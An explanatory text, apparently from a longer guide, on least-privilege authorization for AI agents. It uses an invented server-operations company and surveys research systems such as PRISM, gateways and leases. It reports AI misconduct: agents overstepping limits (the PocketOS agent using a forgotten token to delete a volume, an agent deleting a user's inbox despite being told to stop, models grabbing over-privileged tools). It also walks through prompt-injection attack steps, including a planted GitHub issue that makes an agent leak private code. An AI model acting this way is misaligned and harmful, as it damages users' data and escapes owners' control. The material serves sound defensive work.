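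- Search the agent's machine, its code and its configuration files for keys and tokens. The search has to include files that have nothing to do with the agent's tasks.
- Look up the operations and resources that each credential covers, and whether its holder can create further credentials.
- Repeat the setup test of forbidden operations with each credential, since the documentation may be out of date.
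- Delete the credential, replace it with a narrower one or move it out of the agent's reach.

In the example, the agent loses access to the cloud key on server 7 when the team removes its permission to read secrets. If an administrator also pasted that key into a script on the agent's own machine, the team will find that copy only through the search.

Sometimes no credential is narrow enough. The company's management service might offer only an "operator" account, which can restart services and edit configuration. The agent would then have 200 permissions, even though its written scope lists 160. Zhou and Zhang describe how a restriction can get lost this way. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. Because that credential is valid for any recipient, the mail service would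 deliver the summary to Bob too. The company can put its own component in front of the management service and have it forward only restart requests.

### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

Checking permissions one by one can miss a leak that requires several of them. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a service where developers store and discuss code. A user connects an agent with an older type of token that covers all of the user's repositories, which are folders of code with their own discussion pages. This gives the agent roughly 40 tools to use in all of them, including 16 that can make changes. If the user only wants a summary of one repository's open issues, two read-only tools for that repository are enough.

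An attacker can exploit the difference as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue in a public repository and writes in it that the agent should collect the user's private code and publish it.
2. The agent reads the issue because the user asked for a summary.
3. The agent follows the instruction and reads the private repositories.
4. It posts their contents in the public repository, where the attacker can read them.

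Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of such an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions that in July researchers tricked a GitHub agent into leaking private repository data.

An attacker can make an agent leak private data only if the agent can access that data, reads text from an untrusted source, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak, so the Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of them in one session. The rule defines the third condition more broadly, to include any ability to change the state of a system.

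A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the GitHub attack. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

The invented company's team can do the test faster by labeling each permission, because ten operations form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to discuss one at a time. The labels must also cover permissions outside the 40 servers, such as posting to the ticket system.

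| Permission | Text from outsiders | Private data | Sends data out or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read metrics | No | No | No |
| Read logs | Yes | Yes, if they hold customers' details | No |
| Restart services | No | No | Yes |
| Clear temporary files | No | No | Yes |
| Post to a public ticket | No | No | Yes |

Logs can contain both untrusted text and private data. Under a strict reading of the Rule of Two, an agent that reads them may not restart anything without supervision, so even the four permissions scoped to one alert break the rule. This seems too strict for preventing leaks, because a restart is a poor way to transmit a customer's address, but more reasonable for preventing sabotage, because a planted log line could still cause needless restarts. The public ticket is a greater danger than the restart because it could expose customers' details. The company can make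 its tickets internal and remove those details from the logs before the agent reads them.

Taking a permission away does not remove the danger if the agent has already used it. Suppose the agent reads customers' details in the logs at 02:10, loses access to the logs at 02:20 and gets permission to post publicly at 02:30. It never holds both permissions at once, but the details are still in its working text. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore label the whole session with every permission the agent has held since the session began, and end the session only when the system discards that text. In their simulation, an agent compromised by prompt injection reads private repositories and then asks to propose a change to a public one. The system denies the request, and denies it again half an hour later, when the agent no longer has access to any private repository. They chose the parameters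 to illustrate the design, so the simulation does not test how well the design works.

The invented company's agent saves a note after each alert, and these notes would carry private data and planted instructions into later sessions. The company would have to discard the notes or keep the labels attached to them. Labels can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, and then the owner has to approve an exception. A wrong label is worse, because if the team marks a tool as unable to send data out when it can, the check will allow the leak.

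Using the same permission many times can also be dangerous. Restarting the service on one server at night causes a minor interruption, but restarting it on all 40 at once takes the company offline. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such combined effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Scoping permissions to each alert helps, because an agent working on server 12 then can't restart the other 39.

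### How PRISM finds unnecessary tools

Drawing up a scope by hand is feasible for ten operations but harder when an agent has dozens of tools and many kinds of task, so researchers have tried to automate it. PRISM directly tests whether an agent needs a tool by removing it and checking whether the agent can still finish the task. A more obvious method is to keep the tools that the agent called often in the past, but Luo and colleagues argue that frequent use does not show need.

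In one case, an operations assistant had 47 tools for a terminal, cloud storage, issue tracking, team messaging and email. It had to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With every tool available, it used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a method that chooses permissions based on past use would keep the terminal, which can run any command. Without the terminal, the assistant read copies of the same logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often.

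| Tool removed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Reading cloud files | 5% |
| Creating an issue | 8% |
| Terminal, deleting cloud files or sending email | No clear change |

Luo and colleagues define the necessity of a tool as a difference between two probabilities, given the other tools available:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

For reading cloud files, this is 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88. For the terminal it is close to zero.

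Testing every possible set of 47 tools would take about 141 trillion experiments. PRISM gets by with 512 runs for each collection of test tasks:

1. It runs tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment that it resets each time, with different tools removed. It favours runs whose outcome is uncertain, that include high-risk tools or that leave the agent with few tools.

2. From the outcomes, it trains a model to predict whether a task will succeed with any given set of tools.

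3. It groups tasks with similar needs into roles. More roles allow narrower permissions, and PRISM stops adding them when the benefit levels off. In the experiments it arrived at about seven roles.

4. For each role, it searches for a set of tools with which most tasks should succeed and an attacker could do little. It assumes that the attacker controls one tool and can move to another whenever the output of one can serve as input for the next. It then counts the high-risk tools the attacker could reach from the worst starting point.

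5. It offers several similar sets to an administrator. One version for the bug report task replaced creating issues with commenting on existing ones.

6. When a new task arrives, PRISM assigns a role from the task description alone, so text that the agent reads later can't influence the choice. If two roles seem likely, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

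Luo and colleagues tried the system on 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools and averaged the results over four models from 2024.

| Method | Tools available | Tasks completed | High-risk tools an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Roles from past use (RoleMiner) | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Policies written by hand (Progent) | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

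PRISM cut the attacker's reach to about a sixth while the agents completed nearly as many tasks. In a separate test with 486 prompt injections, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access and in 6.1% with PRISM. The remaining failures were mostly in tasks that required write access.

These are strong results, but they come from simulations, where tools return a narrower range of answers than in live systems. On the collection with the most tools, the agents completed 71.3% of tasks and the attacker could reach 23.6% of the high-risk tools. The comparison with Progent also depends on the policies that Luo and colleagues wrote for it.

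A minimal set of tools can still be unsafe. The assistant that files bug reports keeps the tools for reading cloud files and creating issues, and the logs it reads may contain text written by an attacker. If the issue tracker is public, the assistant has everything required for the leak in the GitHub example. PRISM also assumes that an agent cannot use a tool it does not have. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion command straight to Railway's API, so removing a tool called "delete volume" would not have stopped it.

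### Policies, plans and trusted context as starting points

Other systems start from different information. Progent checks each tool call and its details against a policy it is given, and requires approval before anyone widens that policy. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes MiniScope, which selects the permissions that cover the agent's plan, and Conseca, which derives a policy from context that someone has designated as trusted.

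| System | Starts from | For the 02:10 alert, it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy | Rules that allow certain operations for an alert about a stopped service |
| MiniScope | The agent's proposed plan | A plan to read the metrics and logs of server 12 and restart the shop |
| Conseca | Trusted context | The server's name and the type of alert from the monitoring system |
| PRISM | Sample tasks and a sandbox | Old alerts and copies of the servers |

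Progent suits the company's four kinds of alert because the team can write a short policy for each. A new kind of alert would have no matching policy. MiniScope can handle a new task as soon as the agent has a plan, but the agent may need to read the logs to make one.

Zhou and Zhang point out a further weakness in starting from a plan, which is that the plan may require more access than the task does. To find out why server 12 is slow, for example, an agent might propose copying the logs of all 40 servers to an outside analysis service. A system that fits permissions to the plan would grant everything the plan requires, even though reading server 12's logs would have been enough. Zhou and Zhang recommend first comparing several adequate plans and choosing one that fits within the permissions the agent already has.

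Conseca avoids relying on text from strangers, as long as whoever marks context as trusted does so correctly. However, the monitoring system's fields may contain too little information to distinguish a memory problem from a full disk.

### Scopes that are too wide or too narrow

Parkinson and colleagues warn that a system can overestimate or underestimate the authority a task needs. The clearest evidence comes from the PRISM tests, in which Luo and colleagues compared several ways of predicting which tools a task needs.

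| Method | Correct when one or two tools are missing | Correct when most tools are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting past use | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Asking the model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% |

All three did worse in the second column, which matters more because a narrow scope removes most tools. Even PRISM made both kinds of error. It was wrong about one in eight times when it judged a tool necessary, and it missed about one in thirteen of the necessary tools. RoleMiner's results show that a single scope can have both faults. It discarded tools that agents needed but rarely used, and kept dangerous ones because agents used them often. The company should therefore be wary of simply asking a model which permissions its agent needs, or of copying them from a usage log.

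People don't do this well either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, and a vendor's analysis that found cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are needed for rare repairs, but such repairs can hardly account for the other 99%.

PRISM also assumes that future tasks will resemble the ones it has tested. If the company starts running a new kind of software, its agent will fail more often until somebody updates the roles. NIST's question about agents with unpredictable needs remains open for such tasks.

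With only ten operations, the company can use PRISM's central idea without the rest of the method. The team replays 20 old alerts of each of the four kinds on copies of the servers, removing one operation at a time. That takes 800 runs, plus 80 with nothing removed for comparison. If the agent fixes full disks just as often without permission to clear temporary files, perhaps because restarting a service deletes them, the role shrinks from 160 permissions to 120. The team should then test the remaining three operations together, because if two can substitute for each other, each will look unnecessary while the other is available.

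## Checking permissions at every action

The company's agent now holds four permissions at a time, all on the server that raised the alert, but a written scope does not block a fifth operation. Blocking it requires an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it happens. The company installs one in a gateway, a program that all the agent's commands to the 40 servers must pass through.

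### One restart and one refused deletion

Surapani and colleagues put the permission decision at the tool call, when the model's text is about to affect another system. They describe a call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the content that led to it came from. Arguments are the details that complete an operation, such as the name of the service to restart.

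The company's policy for alerts fits in five rules:

1. While an alert is open, the operations agent may read metrics and logs on the server that the alert names.
2. It may restart the service that the alert names, at most twice per alert.
3. It may delete files on that server inside the directory /tmp.
4. These permissions end when the alert closes, when the engineer takes over the server, or after 15 minutes.
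5. The gateway refuses everything else.

At 02:11 the agent requests a restart of the web shop on server 12, and the gateway handles the request as follows:

1. It identifies the principals. The certificate on the connection belongs to "ops-agent", and the request cites alert 5120. No user is involved. If the engineer had asked for the restart, the gateway would also check the engineer's permissions.
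2. It looks up alert 5120 in the monitoring system, without relying on the model's description of it. The alert has been open since 02:10 and names the web shop on server 12.
3. It compares the operation, the server and the service with the policy. Rule 2 allows the restart, because the agent has not yet restarted anything for this alert.
4. It records the request, the decision, the rule and the version of the policy in a log that the agent cannot change.
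5. It forwards the command to server 12 and adds the result to the record.

A minute later the model gets the cause wrong and tries to free disk space. It sends a request to clear temporary files in /tmp/../data/shop. The two dots mean "go up one directory", so this path leads out of /tmp to the shop's orders.

| | Call at 02:11 | Call at 02:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and task | ops-agent, alert 5120 | ops-agent, alert 5120 |
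| Operation | Restart a service | Clear temporary files |
| Resource | Server 12 | Server 12 |
| Argument | Web shop | /tmp/../data/shop |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 2 | Refused under rule 5 |

A gateway that checked only the operation and the server would have allowed both calls, and so would one that checked whether the path began with "/tmp". The gateway must therefore resolve the path to its actual location before applying rule 3.

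### When an old approval no longer fits

The Five Eyes agencies list checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts work on an alert, as a design risk. A single check would be simpler, but three kinds of change can make its result wrong within minutes.

The task can change, for example when the engineer takes over server 12 for a repair. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) is about agents whose users change their instructions during a task.

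The arguments can change as well. An approval to "restart services on server 12" that was meant for the web shop also covers the database. The gateway should therefore approve one exact call and check the next one separately, even if it uses the same tool.

The agent's context changes with nearly everything it reads. At 02:10 it contains an alert, and by 02:12 it also contains log lines that strangers may have written. A request to post in a public ticket is riskier at 02:12, although the agent's identity and permissions are the same. The gateway can account for this added risk at each call by using the separate record of where content came from, which Surapani and colleagues recommend.

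Even a new approval can become outdated before the server acts on it. If server 12 is overloaded, a restart that the gateway approved at 02:11 may wait in a queue until 02:30. The expiry time in the signed command prevents the server from acting on an outdated approval, provided the server checks it when carrying out the command and not only on arrival.

Saving permission decisions for reuse would gain the company very little. If a check takes 50 milliseconds, 200 checks add ten seconds to the night. A system that handles thousands of calls a second may need to save some decisions, but a withdrawn permission then keeps working until the saved decision expires.

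Users also need a way to withdraw permissions. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they have already given, but few of the research systems do.

### In the tool, in a gateway or on the server

The company could have put the same check in the tool that sends restart commands, or on the servers themselves.

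| Where the check runs | What it can take into account | How a command can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| In the tool | The arguments of its own calls | Through another tool, or directly with the tool's credential |
| In a gateway | All calls that pass through, and the alert behind them | Over a network connection that does not pass through the gateway |
| On the target server | Every request that reaches its management service, from any sender | Through another interface to the same data, or with an administrator's access to the server |

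A permission check in the tool is the easiest kind to write but also the easiest to bypass. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly, which would have bypassed any such check. An agent that can edit files on its own machine may also be able to change the tool's code.

A gateway can apply one policy to many tools, especially if they use MCP, because all the calls then have the same format. The gateway built for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a proxy that reads the list of tools when the agent asks what is available, and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls one. But an agent that can run commands in a terminal can bypass the gateway by opening a connection that doesn't use MCP. The company prevents this by having its servers accept management connections only from the gateway, and by keeping the servers'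 credentials in a broker behind it.

The gateway can still check only what the agent requests. A tool called "repair service" might restart a program and rewrite its configuration, but the gateway would receive both as one call. Similarly, /tmp/cache may look like an ordinary directory but be a link to /data/shop. Only server 12 can detect the link, as it deletes the files.

The server is therefore the best place to enforce limits that should always hold, even against someone using a stolen credential. But it usually has little information about the task. Server 12 can recognise "ops-agent" without having a record of whether alert 5120 is still open. The owner must also protect every interface that gives access to the same data, including older ones like Railway's API endpoint.

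The company can check permissions at both the servers and the gateway. The servers limit the agent to the 160 permissions in its role, and the gateway narrows these to four for each alert. Someone who gets around the gateway then has 160 permissions instead of 400. The agent must have no way to edit the policy in either place, since one added rule could restore every permission the team has removed.

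### Telling the model to use little privilege

An agent may not follow an instruction to "use the least privilege you need", though writing one is much easier than checking permissions at every action. In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

One incident doesn't show how often models ignore such limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested how models choose between lower-privilege and higher-privilege tools when either would do the job. Its 544 scenarios covered eight fields, including databases, coding and infrastructure. Each gave the model a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the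 task alone, so a model never needed a higher-privilege one. One of the two checking models, GPT-5.2, was also among the 11 models tested.

The lower-privilege tools always failed on the first call, with a temporary error such as a lost connection, and worked on the second. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. A model had five turns, and the researchers counted a failure if the model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

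Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks, the closest to the invented company's work, produced some of the highest rates. Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose a powerful tool in 7.1% of the infrastructure scenarios, though it never chose one in the business scenarios.

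In one scenario, a user asked the model Qwen3-4B to raise a service's request limit from 100 to 500 in a staging environment. Three tools could change only staging, but the model immediately called an administrator's override that skips the usual validation.

More often, the better models switched to a powerful tool after a modest one failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after one modest tool had failed and in another 35 after two had failed. This matters for an operations agent, which works mostly when something is already broken. The study's tools always failed at first, so its overall rates would probably be lower with reliable tools. Everything was simulated, and companies have since released newer models.

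Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, did not carry over. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model that use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.
- An instruction to prefer low privileges, and to retry at the same level before moving up, helped at first. Its effect weakened once the modest tools had failed.
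- Further training on this specific choice worked best. The researchers showed the models good examples and then rewarded them for finishing with modest tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests.

The further training used the same pattern of tools that fail once and then work, so it may help less with other kinds of failure. The 27% figure is still more than one scenario in four.

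In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the related habit of calling more tools than a request requires. They used 720 requests about private data in fields such as banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each field. Annotators marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal words of each request. Each request came in precise, moderate and vague wordings with the same minimal set, and a program compared that set with the tools the model called.

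All seven models called too many tools, on average 1.72 times as many as necessary. With precise wording they called almost no extra tools, but with vague wording they called 2.7 times the minimum. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a tool is necessary, *M* the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and *E* the cost of calling an extra one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Calling is therefore the better choice whenever

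*p* > *E* / (*E* + *M*)

If omitting a necessary tool is nine times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, the model should call every tool with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and do not claim that models make the calculation.

They also compared five instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Tools called, relative to the minimum | Necessary tools called |
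|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| First state what the user wants | 1.74 | 96% |
| If the request is ambiguous, ask a question | 1.09 | 74% |

Simply telling the models to follow least privilege removed most of the excess, but they also left out necessary tools. The low figure for asking questions is partly an artefact of the test, which didn't answer the model's questions and counted them as inaction. Only the exact list reduced the excess without leaving out necessary tools, and writing it requires knowing the right tools beforehand. Adding unnecessary tools to the list increased the models' extra calls roughly in proportion. A company that has an exact list can enforce it in a gateway, which works whether or not the model follows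 instructions.

In another test, the models planned their calls, justified each one from the user's words and removed those they could not justify. On moderate and vague requests, this cut unnecessary access to private data by 43%, while the share of necessary tools called fell from 94% to 89%. Justifying the calls without removing any slightly increased unnecessary access.

The definition of excess is strict. For "Give me an update on my finances", only the current account balance counted as necessary, though many people would expect their savings too. People who judged a sample of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted.

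Instructions and training are still useful alongside a gateway. If the policy permits restarting one service and restarting the whole server, the gateway will allow either, and the company depends on the model to choose the less disruptive option.

### Rules written by users

The company's infrastructure team can write the policy that the enforcement point applies for 40 servers, but an assistant that handles email and payments needs rules from its user. In August 2026, Yan tested whether user-written rules protect people, with 113 participants who had no professional software background.

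Each participant supervised a simulated assistant for one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, while the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

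| | Approves every action | Model reviews first | Writes own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the reviewing model. Only the 20-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

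The enforcement worked, but participants' rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was ready to act, and they then said yes most of the time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of 35 participants chose a "never" rule for private information, although it would have blocked nothing the tasks required. Even so, people in all three groups felt in control.

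The study doesn't explain why people who had written rules approved more. They made their decisions in about 11 minutes, with none of their own money or messages at risk, and the four broad categories may have left them little choice but "ask". Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan added participants to the third group later, but the gap was similar among the first participants, who were randomised. The participants were everyday users, so the results don't show that engineers write weak policies. But the results suggest counting how many rules in a policy are set to "ask", since at the company each of these passes the decision to one engineer in the middle of the night.

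Rules written in everyday language also need a component that identifies which tools delete things or spend money. Yan's proxy has a model classify each tool from its name and description. When the rule was "never", the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

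### Add-ons that do more than the task needs

The skills a company installs may also undermine its policy. Skills are add-ons that combine written instructions with code, and they can make an agent do things nobody requested. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records a user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. Its instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and the user's command history.

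Sending a report is legitimate if the user wants to share it, so a scanner that sorts skills into safe and malicious can't settle the matter. SkillScope examines individual steps:

1. It maps every action in the skill's instructions and code, with the order and conditions in which they run.
2. It compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and picks out the doubtful ones.
3. It writes user requests that would lead to a doubtful action, and runs the skill twice for each request in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without.
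4. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the task succeeded without it. An action that was unauthorized or unnecessary counts as excessive for that request.
5. It rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it.

PRISM tests necessity in a similar way, but it removes whole tools, whereas SkillScope can remove one step of a script.

In a test on 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 that had none. Wu and colleagues also ran it on 68,312 public skills and found excessive actions in 6,590, nearly one in ten. A manual check of 300 of these suggested that about 94% of the findings were right. The excessive actions came from the written instructions far more often than from the code, in 5,541 skills compared with 1,498.

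In the labelled set, the rewriting reduced cases of excessive action from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still succeeded. Deleting the actions instead would have broken 105 of those tasks. Most of the new conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions, which work only if the agent's model follows them. In some of the 54 remaining cases, the model did not pick out the condition from the surrounding text.

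The company should therefore inspect each version of a skill before installing it, and still enforce its policy outside the model. If a disk-cleaning skill includes an instruction to change a firewall rule, the gateway will block the change. A script inside the skill could try to contact a server directly, so scripts should run in a container that can reach the servers only through the gateway.

### What checks on single actions miss

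A series of actions can cause harm even if the policy allows each one. Suppose the web shop takes a minute to start, and the monitoring system reports it as unresponsive during that minute. Each time the agent restarts the shop, a new alert arrives and rule 2 allows two more restarts, so the agent could keep the shop closed all night without breaking a rule.

The gateway can count restarts across alerts and allow, for example, three per hour for one service. That ends the loop, but if the shop really crashes four times in an hour, the gateway refuses the fourth repair and the engineer has to get up. Tracking what a session has read, as Parkinson and colleagues propose, catches leaks that take several steps but also blocks some legitimate transfers.

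*PolicyGuide* (2026) checks a whole workflow. Before it authorizes a tool that changes something, the results of other tools must confirm every condition that the policy sets for that tool. The checking model must not add conditions, because these would cause needless refusals. The company could require current metrics to show that the shop is down before any restart. This adds a metrics check to each repair, and the agent can't repair anything while the metrics are unavailable. The rule would also block restarts when the shop is running but very slow, unless the team writes a separate condition for that case.

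An attacker can also exploit a tool that the agent is permitted to use. For example, the policy may let the agent post repair suggestions in an internal ticket. If someone plants a log line that leads the model to recommend opening a firewall port, the gateway allows the post because the server, operation and ticket number are all correct. The engineer may then follow the harmful advice in the text.

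A second model could compare each action with the task. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model held back all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the tasks required. The sample was small and came from one scripted day, and the test included no text written to deceive the reviewer. If each review took three seconds, it would add 12 seconds to handling an alert with four actions, and ten minutes over the whole night.

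Wrong refusals accumulate faster than delay. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of actions, an alert with four actions has a 7.8% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98⁴). At 50 alerts a night, that interrupts about four repairs. The company can reserve the slow, error-prone checks for restarts and posts, and use only fixed rules for metrics.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to check. They move a pointer and type, so the gateway receives "click at 640, 410" instead of "restart the web shop on server 12". The button at that position may be labeled "Restart" on one page and "Delete volume" on the next. A second model could interpret the screen before every click, but if a restart takes 20 clicks and each review takes three seconds, the reviews add a minute. The page may also change between the review and the click.

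Limits on the target system work better here, because a click to delete a volume still sends the server a request under some account. If that account has no permission to delete volumes, the server can reject the request without any information about the screen. The company can also replace the screen with a tool that performs only the restart. Some older administration consoles offer only a full administrator's account and no API, and the company would do better to leave those to the engineer.

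## Temporary extra access and human approval

The gateway has so far given the agent four permissions for each alert, all on the affected server. This is too narrow when the web shop on server 12 is slow because of its database on server 30. The company therefore makes the 80 permissions to read metrics and logs on all 40 servers the agent's baseline, which it always holds. The 80 permissions to restart services and clear temporary files are available only as leases, which each cover one task and expire automatically. The wider read access adds a risk, because a planted log line on server 12 could now lead the agent to read the logs of the other 39 servers.

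### From the request to the end of the lease

At 02:11 the agent has read the logs of server 12 and needs to make a repair.

1. The agent states the task, the operations, the resource and the duration. It asks to restart services and clear temporary files on server 12 for ten minutes, for alert 5120. A request for "access to fix the shop" would be too vague to check.

2. The issuer, which creates the agent's credentials, compares the request with a fixed upper limit. The company's limit is the 80 write permissions, on at most two servers at once, for ten minutes. A request to delete a volume fails here, and the issuer doesn't pass it on to the engineer.

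3. The issuer approves the request under a rule or asks a person. The company's rule covers the server that an open alert names. If the agent also wants to restart the database on server 30, which no alert names, the issuer asks the on-call engineer.

4. The issuer creates a credential for the approved operations, which expires at 02:21. The gateway checks it at every command.

5. The issuer withdraws the lease earlier if the alert closes, the engineer takes over the server or the agent gives the lease up. An agent that needs more time must make a new request.

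The expiry time is part of the credential, so the lease ends even if the agent misbehaves or the issuer crashes. Early withdrawal is less exact because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, it takes time to reach every system, and commands already under way will finish. Letting a restart finish is desirable, since stopping it halfway could leave the shop offline.

### Permission-minutes with and without leases

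One permission held for one minute is a permission-minute. If each of the 50 alerts leads to a lease of two write permissions for ten minutes, the agent's write access adds up to

50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 permission-minutes a day.

If all 80 write permissions stood all day, the total would be

80 × 1,440 = 115,200 permission-minutes.

Leasing reduces the agent's write access to about 0.9% of that. The agent has usually found the cause before it asks, so it could often lease just one of the two operations, which would halve the figure. The 80 read permissions remain active all day and add 115,200 permission-minutes, so the total for reading and writing falls by only about half.

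Granting change access only during alerts helps most against a thief who copies the agent's credential when there is no alert, because that credential allows no changes. It helps less against instructions planted in a log line. The agent reads that line while handling an alert, just before it gets a lease, and an attacker who can crash the shop can choose when this happens. Limiting the lease to two operations on one server is more useful against this attack.

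### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed adding a price to leases, so that an agent has a reason to ask for less and return it sooner. They call the idea elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

- The baseline is what the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most the agent may hold unless its owner changes the policy. For the company's agent, this would be the baseline plus the 80 write permissions.
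- The ceiling forbids dangerous operations and combinations, such as the three conditions in the Agents Rule of Two. The agent cannot buy its way past it.
- Leases provide everything between the baseline and the envelope. More powerful permissions have shorter maximum leases, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for the leases and refills over time. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws them all.

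The cost of the leases at any moment is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

- *ρ* is the cost rate, in budget units per minute.
- Σ means that one adds up *h* × *w* for every lease the agent holds.
- *w* is the weight for the permission's power, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. It is 1 for an agent that has made no earlier requests. Each earlier request, even a refused one, adds up to 0.25 in the worked example, and this addition halves every 30 minutes. The issuer fixes *h* when it grants the lease.
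- *s*, the stiffness, grows as the session approaches the ceiling. It equals 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three Rule of Two conditions, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third.

Because *s* multiplies the whole sum, a new lease that brings the session closer to the ceiling also raises the price of the leases the agent already holds. An agent therefore can't lower the total price by assembling a risky combination in small steps.

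In the worked example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in a public GitHub repository. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so *s* starts at 1.5.

1. At minute 40, the agent leases permission to read the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units over six minutes.
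2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and leases permission to write. Writing to a public repository can send data out, so *s* rises to 3. The earlier request raises *h* for the new lease to about 1.22. Both leases together now cost 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
3. At minute 52, the repair is done and the agent returns both leases. The last six minutes cost about 84 units, which brings the total to 93.

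If the agent had leased both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in all, and held write access for 20 minutes instead of six.

Later in the example, a planted instruction leads the agent to collect private code. It leases read access to one more private repository each minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 with eight repositories. The budget does not cover a ninth. The issuer combines the request for the ninth with the next 21 requests into a single question to the owner, who would see that an agent summarising issues is asking for 22 private repositories. Soon after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight leases.

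By then the agent has had access to private code for 11 to 18 minutes per repository, which is long enough to copy it. Only the ceiling stopped the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a budget limits exposure, not harm. Where misuse can't be undone, they would put the access under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has tested yet. The main open question is whether a model that sees the prices would choose cheaper plans, ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents under four conditions: no price information, an instruction to prefer low privileges, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget.

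The budget would limit an agent even if its model ignored the prices, but only if all access to the systems went through the issuer. An agent that found a token in a forgotten file, as the PocketOS agent did, could use it without drawing on the budget.

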